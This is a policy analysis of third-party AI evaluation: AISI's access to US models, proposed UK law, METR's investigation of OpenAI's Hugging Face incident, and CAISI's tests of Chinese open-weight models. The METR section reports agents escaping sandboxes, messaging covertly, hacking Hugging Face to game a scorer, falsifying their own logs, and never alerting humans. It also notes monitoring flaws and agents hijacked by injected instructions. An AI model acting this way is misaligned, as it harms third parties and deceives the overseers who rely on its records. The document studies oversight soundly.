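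It is less clear how much access AISI regained. Narayan named only Argon, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* stated that AISI once again had major US models before release. But The Indian Express pointed out that the government's announcement did not list them all, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It was therefore unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

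### Who was resisting

Other evidence suggests that the US government was behind the restriction, although the first reports made Anthropic look like the reluctant party. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, so it was probably not retaliating against AISI for its recent unflattering account of Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch announcement said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad, as Stan reported. OpenAI, which had shared Astra with AISI only weeks earlier, received the same request.

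AISI's access to Astra casts slight doubt on the American official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model. The claim could still be true if US testers had finished with Astra before AISI received it, because the White House was asking to test first, not for a permanent ban. But if a company launches a model as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test it before release.

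Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had "blocked" testing bodies outside the US, but Politico described a request, which the companies could formally have declined. Refusing would have been risky for Anthropic. In June the same government had used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, so the company had good reason to treat the request as a warning.

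The formula from the previous section shows why AISI's usual offer could not solve this. A developer cooperates if D ≤ (q − r)L, where q is the chance of a sanction if it refuses and r the chance if it complies. A sanction normally follows refusal, but here the risk came from complying with AISI. Suppose a developer saw no risk in withholding a model from AISI, but a 10% chance that sharing it early would lead to an American sanction costing $400 million. The right-hand side is then (0 − 0.1) × $400 million, or −$40 million. The developer would share the model only if AISI's testing were worth at least $40 million more to it than the testing cost, and few evaluations are worth that much. Once the White House dropped its objection, r fell back to zero, and the testing again needed only to be worth at least what it cost the developer.

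That would explain why access could return without any new British law or penalty, but not why the White House changed its mind. Narayan credited conversations with the Americans and a long relationship of trust. The British announcement, as carried by WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. A minister would be expected to give that account, and the administration was also becoming more worried about AI for reasons of its own. On 9 October its new task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters presented the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international safety work. Diplomacy may have restored access, or the administration may already have been changing its position.

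In either case, the outcome depended on negotiations between governments, and AISI could only supply ministers with arguments. In July 2026, after the export-control order, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* had already warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technologies. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wanted a realistic plan for British capabilities in critical areas. A British model would make the country less dependent, but it would not help AISI learn what American models can do. Narayan was careful not to call the October outcome permanent, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any outcome will last.

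### The case for a regulator that can stop a model

The episode helped those who wanted a law. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The report, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no statutory power to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims and no power to halt unsafe development or deployment. It praises AISI's expertise but notes that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation.

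Developers had told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. The committee found this less reassuring than it sounded, because each company sets its own threshold for "unsafe" and judges whether its model has crossed it. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking up. Some models cannot be recalled once enough people have copied them, so a power that applies only after release may come too late.

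The committee's answer is to divide the work. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk the country should accept. AISI would provide the technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the requirements, with powers to:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
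- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. The law would also cover testing before deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and a law that applied only from deployment would not have covered that incident.

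Separating the regulator from AISI would allow AISI's scientists to report a worrying result without also having to decide whether to shut a product down, and would allow a company to dispute that decision without attacking the people who ran the tests. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also found that British regulators cannot test systems before release or prevent their release, but it instead recommends one regulator for AI as a whole, with a remit well beyond catastrophic risks.

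A British regulator's power to stop a model would be strongest over sales in Britain. Most frontier training happens abroad, and if the regulator ordered a pause in California, its leverage would be whatever the company stood to lose in Britain. Google DeepMind has more to lose there than most because its headquarters are in London. For the others, the threat is limited to losing the British market, and a company that finds the terms too burdensome can launch everywhere else first.

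### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government had already begun to act, though less directly, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill updates 2018 rules for operators of essential services such as energy, transport and healthcare, and adds powers over some of their critical suppliers. It did not start out as an AI law, but on 4 September, three days after the release of Mythos 5.1, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

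In the 12 October speech that confirmed the return of testing, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the bill would deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims of such incidents, and not to AI companies.

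A week later the government tabled an amendment that seems to go further than the speech. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the amendment, says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, and would let it impose sanctions on those that did not comply. It says the amendment would apply to companies anywhere in the world, because a developer could count as a critical supplier, and come under the law along with its model, if a British energy company or data centre relied on that model or on a product derived from its published weights.

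Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment of 19 October much more modestly, as a way for the government to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Both descriptions could be right. Investigating an incident properly may require inspecting the developer and testing its model, and a clause written for that purpose can give ministers more power than they say they need. Much will depend on the secondary legislation, which is to follow consultation with industry.

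Some peers wanted to give AISI a legal role. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator with a wide remit, which the government was resisting.

Ministers introduced their clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. Her complaint about the process is fair whatever the merits of the powers, because a law that lets ministers inspect foreign companies deserves more than an afternoon's debate. The clause had not changed AISI's position by the end of November. On 18 November the committee still counted statutory access among the missing powers, and at the end of the month the prime minister was still relying on persuasion. According to 10 Downing Street, he had spoken to the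 heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the last weekend of November and had asked AISI to publish a letter that briefed him on the growing risks.

### Whether compulsion would destroy trust

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that the best access depends on willing cooperation. A statute can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to oblige its engineers to explain an odd result, suggest a better test or mention a problem that AISI has not thought to ask about. A developer that fears a penalty may send every question through its lawyers and provide only what the order specifies. If AISI's findings could lead to a ban, the developer would also have a reason to hide the weaknesses that it now asks AISI to find.

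This is a real drawback, and the committee's separate regulator would only partly reduce it. A developer would know that AISI's evidence was going to the body with the power to stop its model. Under a voluntary system, that could be enough to make it withhold the model, which is LawAI's worry about the new German institute. The committee's plan would make withholding unlawful, so the more likely problem is grudging cooperation.

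But voluntary access can be grudging too, and a company can end it without giving a reason. The law could also require more than handing over the model, such as a version without refusal training, a minimum testing period and a named engineer to answer questions. It could limit what the regulator may do with any information a company volunteers beyond that. Developers would still have reasons to cooperate well, because AISI would still find their bugs and have secret knowledge that they lack. The power to compel access could be a last resort that goes unused for years while developers provide access by agreement.

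Smith also objects that regulation delays Britain's access to the models it needs for its own defence. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. These figures are weak evidence against compulsory testing. Britain had no such testing at the time, so something else must have caused the delays there. The EU's higher figure is consistent with its stricter laws discouraging releases, but the difference is four percentage points, and the AI Act is only one of several European laws that might make a developer wary.

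A British access law would have done little about Mythos 5.1. On Smith's account, the clause applies to a developer because someone in Britain depends on its model, and nobody in Britain had Mythos 5.1. A duty to share would have been more useful for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which their developers were selling to the public. It would have given both companies a respectable reason to turn down a White House request, because British law would have required them to share. It would not have protected them against a formal American order, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments will usually obey the one that can harm it more. AISI would then need Washington's consent as well as a statute. The committee wants ministers to publish their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, and to include cooperation on model access. It adds that seeking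 an international agreement should not delay a domestic law.

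## Independent evaluators: METR's investigation of OpenAI

When AISI lost access to some American models, British ministers could raise the matter with the US government. METR is a private nonprofit with no government to argue for it and no legal right of access. Yet in August 2026 it published a 91-page account of a serious security failure at OpenAI, using records OpenAI had given it. In exchange for the records, METR accepted limits on the questions it could answer and let OpenAI remove non-public information from the text.

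### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. It kept them in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have stopped them from affecting anything outside, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got onto the internet, found ways to leave messages for one another and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

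Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later, and on 21 July it disclosed that its agents were responsible. It gave few details at first. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions, while the company promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

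On 28 July METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead or at least review those investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The next day OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, and METR's team started work at OpenAI's premises that evening. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had already been testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system since 21 July, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* later reported.

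### The questions in scope

The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

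METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also lists what the agreement excluded. In July, METR had proposed examining how such behaviour arises in training, whether it belongs to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but the agreement covered none of these questions. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

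OpenAI had a lot to lose from the excluded questions. In its technical report, published on the same day as METR's, OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using an internal system as an improvised message board, but OpenAI wrote that on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. An outside investigator would have wanted to know who gave that advice and what they understood at the time. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the episode, but the public has only the company's account of it.

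### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. OpenAI at first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. The team started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more on request and, late on the final day, every message from the main message board. In total, the team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed even to its own researchers.

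In its first draft, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how complete the records were. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a list of what it would need for a fuller picture. It also offered to continue without those records, provided it could clearly describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying the complete data would take a long time to assemble, and invited the team back for two more days.

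METR then measured the gap by picking 100 messages at random and searching its transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the writers of only three. Its second draft said it might have missed important events. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited METR back a third time and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search whose terms METR knew. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 99 to agents in its enlarged collection.

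The extra records changed the findings. METR did not learn until its third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI may have supplied the records because it wanted an accurate report. But METR's insistence on describing the gap gave OpenAI another reason, since a report based on less than a third of the evidence would have been a poor endorsement. Even an evaluator that cannot compel disclosure can insist on telling readers which evidence it did not see.

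### Findings and blind spots

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises whose creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had misjudged the scorer, and within hours they had worked out answers that OpenAI's version of it would have accepted.

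OpenAI's own analysis supports this explanation. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to do so. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries, though all of those METR found were small trials. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, and METR saw only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people.

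The conclusions about motive and deception are less certain than the numbers. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. Wijk called it "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. METR also had no transcripts from the agents that went on to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network by 19 July.

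### Control over the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. As a partial safeguard, METR stated on the front page whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention, and it reported no such removals. To protect trade secrets, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others.

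OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and refuse METR access next time. The reader was right about METR's dependence, but OpenAI's control had limits. The published report still described hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company, and it specified which subjects the agreement had put off limits. Changes of emphasis are harder to detect than redactions, though, and METR's footnote gives readers reason to suspect that there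 were some.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its main response on 18 August, eight days before METR's report came out. It had paused training for two weeks and was introducing new security protocols, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. On 26 August OpenAI described stricter sandbox isolation, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and much more computing power for monitoring agents' reasoning.

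It is hard to say how much METR contributed to this. OpenAI had received METR's first draft at the start of August and wrote that the assessment had informed its own analysis. But METR had no mandate to examine remedies. The attack gave OpenAI enough reason to act, and the company also cited the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model.

The separate test of OpenAI's monitoring system is better evidence that evaluators can prompt changes. METR and Redwood found one flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and another that could have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security limits. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also had its own reasons to fix those flaws. Neither case shows that METR could make the company do something it wanted to avoid.

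### What METR had to bargain with

OpenAI needed people to believe its account of the attack. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check important findings, but critics had more reason to trust an evaluator that took no fee. METR normally refuses payment for such assessments, though it accepts free computing credits. METR could also have declined the terms, or quit and explained why, which would have been awkward for OpenAI while executives and journalists were demanding answers. In the formula used earlier, METR's endorsement reduces D, the net burden of cooperating. METR has no sanction of its own, so it adds nothing to L.

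METR would also have lost a lot by walking away. It would have learned little about the attack, and OpenAI would still have published its own report. OpenAI probably needed an endorsement most in the first weeks, when the public knew least, but METR will need access again for the next incident and the next model, which gives it a reason to accept narrow terms.

Developers may limit an evaluator's access because they worry about lawsuits and regulators as well as rivals. California later sued OpenAI over the attack, and the European Commission reportedly asked the company how it contains and tests its models. Both could have acted without METR's report, but a developer's lawyers might well advise against showing an evaluator anything that could help a case against the company.

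Competition among evaluators weakens their bargaining position, because if METR refuses a restriction, a developer can offer the work to another organisation that accepts it. A common set of minimum terms would make this harder, but evaluators have not agreed on one, and the terms they have accepted from OpenAI differ widely.

| Evaluation at OpenAI | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR with Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Six days; about 1,300 transcripts; interviews with staff | Detailed report; OpenAI could redact, but METR could say if important material was missing |
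| METR and Redwood, monitoring system | Three weeks; internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary; METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research, covert behaviour by models | Four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests and results | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

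Deeper access did not give the evaluators more freedom to publish. In the monitoring project, METR and Redwood saw internal code, but only OpenAI received their full 61-page report. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Apollo's agreement, one of four that OpenAI announced on 16 November, gives the evaluator better protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can therefore still keep some information out of the report by refusing to confirm it, but Apollo may disclose the refusal.

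### Employee-like access

The November agreements fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. On 12 September he said that the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes this as a promise of "employee-like access". Under the agreements, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in a single large training run, a narrower project than the survey it proposed in October.

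The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, and its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this arrangement looked much like contract work. He welcomed the four projects as a first step but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

Employees' willingness to talk also affects what an evaluator can learn. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. In Financial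 Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI on access. In October it announced that METR staff would get office space, equipment and access to internal tools. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that Anthropic told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the designs of its models. But access to information does not guarantee the right to publish it. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, noted METR's disclosure that the public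 version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore could not judge that evidence for themselves.

### The White House Accord and the choice of auditor

OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. The Accord provides for outside auditors or experts but has no enforcement mechanism. It could still increase demand for audits, because a company that has made a public commitment needs someone to carry them out. That would give evaluators more work and perhaps more room to negotiate. But a company can also meet a loosely worded commitment by choosing the least demanding evaluator. The four organisations OpenAI chose are credible, so its choice is not evidence that it did this. The risk is greater with a company that cares less about its reputation among safety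 researchers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly a market for pollution audits can work when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 factories over two years. About half stayed under the usual system, in which each factory hired its own auditor. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

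Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the character of the firms. Factories audited under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

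Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from their main comparison how much of the improvement came from the payment method. Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could close a factory, whereas nobody is required to act on METR's findings. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about why an AI agent behaved as it did.

Even so, the experiment suggests what an independent audit system for AI would need. METR already refuses fees, but a developer can still reward or punish it by granting or withholding access. Paying evaluators from a common fund would not remove that pressure if developers still chose the evaluator and set the terms. Someone other than the developer would have to assign evaluators and settle the minimum access and publication rights in advance. A government institute such as AISI or CAISI could then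 repeat a sample of the tests, as the independent staff did in Gujarat.

Current proposals cover parts of such a system. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee doing similar research. The LessWrong reader who disputed the report's independence wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making investigations compulsory for serious incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures. He is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that The Indian Express described as creating a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut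 down dangerous models.

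## Testing a model without its developer's permission

OpenAI decided which records METR could see. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that kind of control, because outsiders can run the model themselves. Since 2025 CAISI has published evaluations of open-weight models from several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models), without needing the companies' agreement.

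### What published weights allow

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers in April 2026, using the settings DeepSeek recommends (CAISI, 2026). It repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check its setup and got matching results. DeepSeek could not shorten the testing, substitute a weaker version or edit the report.

Testers who have a model's weights can also retrain it to remove its refusals, so they don't need the developer to supply a helpful-only version. For closed American models, CAISI relies on its voluntary agreements to get such versions.

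Refusing to cooperate therefore gains the developer very little. A company might normally refuse in order to hide a weakness, but once the weights are public, outsiders may find it anyway. The company may even have a modest reason to help, because it could point out testers' mistakes before they publish.

### The results for DeepSeek and Kimi

| Model and date of report | Compared with | Main results |
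|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | 40% on the hacking test Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5; 93.1% on a mathematics test, against 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the US frontier; 32% on a hacking test, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
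| Kimi K3, July 2026 (jointly with AISI) | GLM-5.2, leading US models | 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the US models |

The first report also covered security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The hijacking results matter to any business that wants to build on the model. The jailbreak figure is less useful for judging the risk from determined criminals, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards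 however strong they are, as CAISI noted when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 was behind, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then converts them to a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

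V4's results varied by subject, so its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved less than half as many hacking tasks, and CAISI had to estimate the hacking figure from a subset of the test. CAISI reasonably weighted its five subjects equally, but someone worried about cyberattacks would give hacking far more weight.

On DeepSeek's own tests, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's less favorable result came partly from tests that are not public, including one in which models rewrite software in another programming language. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, but keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. CAISI also committed to its set of tests in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked the ones on which DeepSeek did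 badly.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was only 3% behind the best American model. The estimate used LiveBench, a ranking based on questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the American model scored 83.4. This does not contradict CAISI's estimate of the gap in months, because a few points on one test cannot be converted into months.

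### Kimi K3 and the choice of comparison

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

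K3 did better on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest models in earlier tests had succeeded in six or seven out of ten. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3's one success shows that it can attack small, poorly protected networks once someone has given it access.

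Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the report does not identify the American models included in its averages. This makes it hard to judge whether K3 was months behind the models most people use or behind a few exceptional ones.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards. This is the right way to compare maximum ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, so the scores probably overstate how much safer K3 is in practice.

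### The political framing

In NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The choice of subject was also political, since President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which includes helping to secure American dominance of international standards. That task gives the centre an interest in unflattering results for Chinese companies.

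The findings look less partisan than the announcement. In 2025 CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. In 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI also acknowledged that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released and that it advanced what open-weight models could do.

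Advocates sometimes overstate CAISI's findings. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, August 2026), a former State Department official wrote that CAISI had found that each new Chinese model agreed more with Communist Party positions, in Chinese, English and other languages. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, much the same as an earlier DeepSeek model, and with only 7% in English.

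The same article argues that joint testing with allies makes results harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. AISI's involvement in the K3 assessment helps because Britain has less commercial interest in American companies' success. But better measurements may not settle the political argument. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning.

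### Too late to prevent a release

Testing published weights happens too late to prevent their release. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If CAISI found that an open-weight model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could publish a report to warn hospitals and police, but criminals would also learn which model to download. An evaluator might then do better to brief other authorities privately before deciding how much to publish.

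The weights also reveal little about how a company works, because they don't include its training records, the safety tests it ran or any stronger model it keeps for itself. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of using restricted American chips and of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Odd similarities between the two models' answers might support the accusation about Fable 5, but an investigator would need Moonshot's purchase records or computer logs to establish that it used restricted chips.

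An institute that can test a model freely may still be unable to publish the results. The former State Department official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the national cyber director and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The K3 report still came out the following month, but according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped.

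Sharing the work with a foreign institute offers some protection, because a US government order would not stop that institute's testing. AISI has published its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, and UK AISI planned to examine K3 more fully once the weights were available.

### Whether publication changed anything

Governments were restricting DeepSeek before CAISI published its first report. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, banned its app from state devices in January 2025, eight months earlier. The debate over wider American bans in 2026 also had other causes. The Business Times linked the threat of bans to accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models.

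CAISI's work may yet affect what the government buys. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, develop ways to assess AI tools, according to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026). The agreement did not ban any model. The Commerce Department could also use test results to justify restrictions on hosting Chinese models, as the Just Security article recommends, but CAISI would not make that decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that no federal agency or AI company is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

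There is little sign that customers left. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf adopted models from Z.ai, and in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese developers to gain more of the market. Companies can still prefer a low-priced model with a poor security score, especially if they add their own protections. Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had, but CAISI's evaluation could not have caused this because it was published after that month ended.

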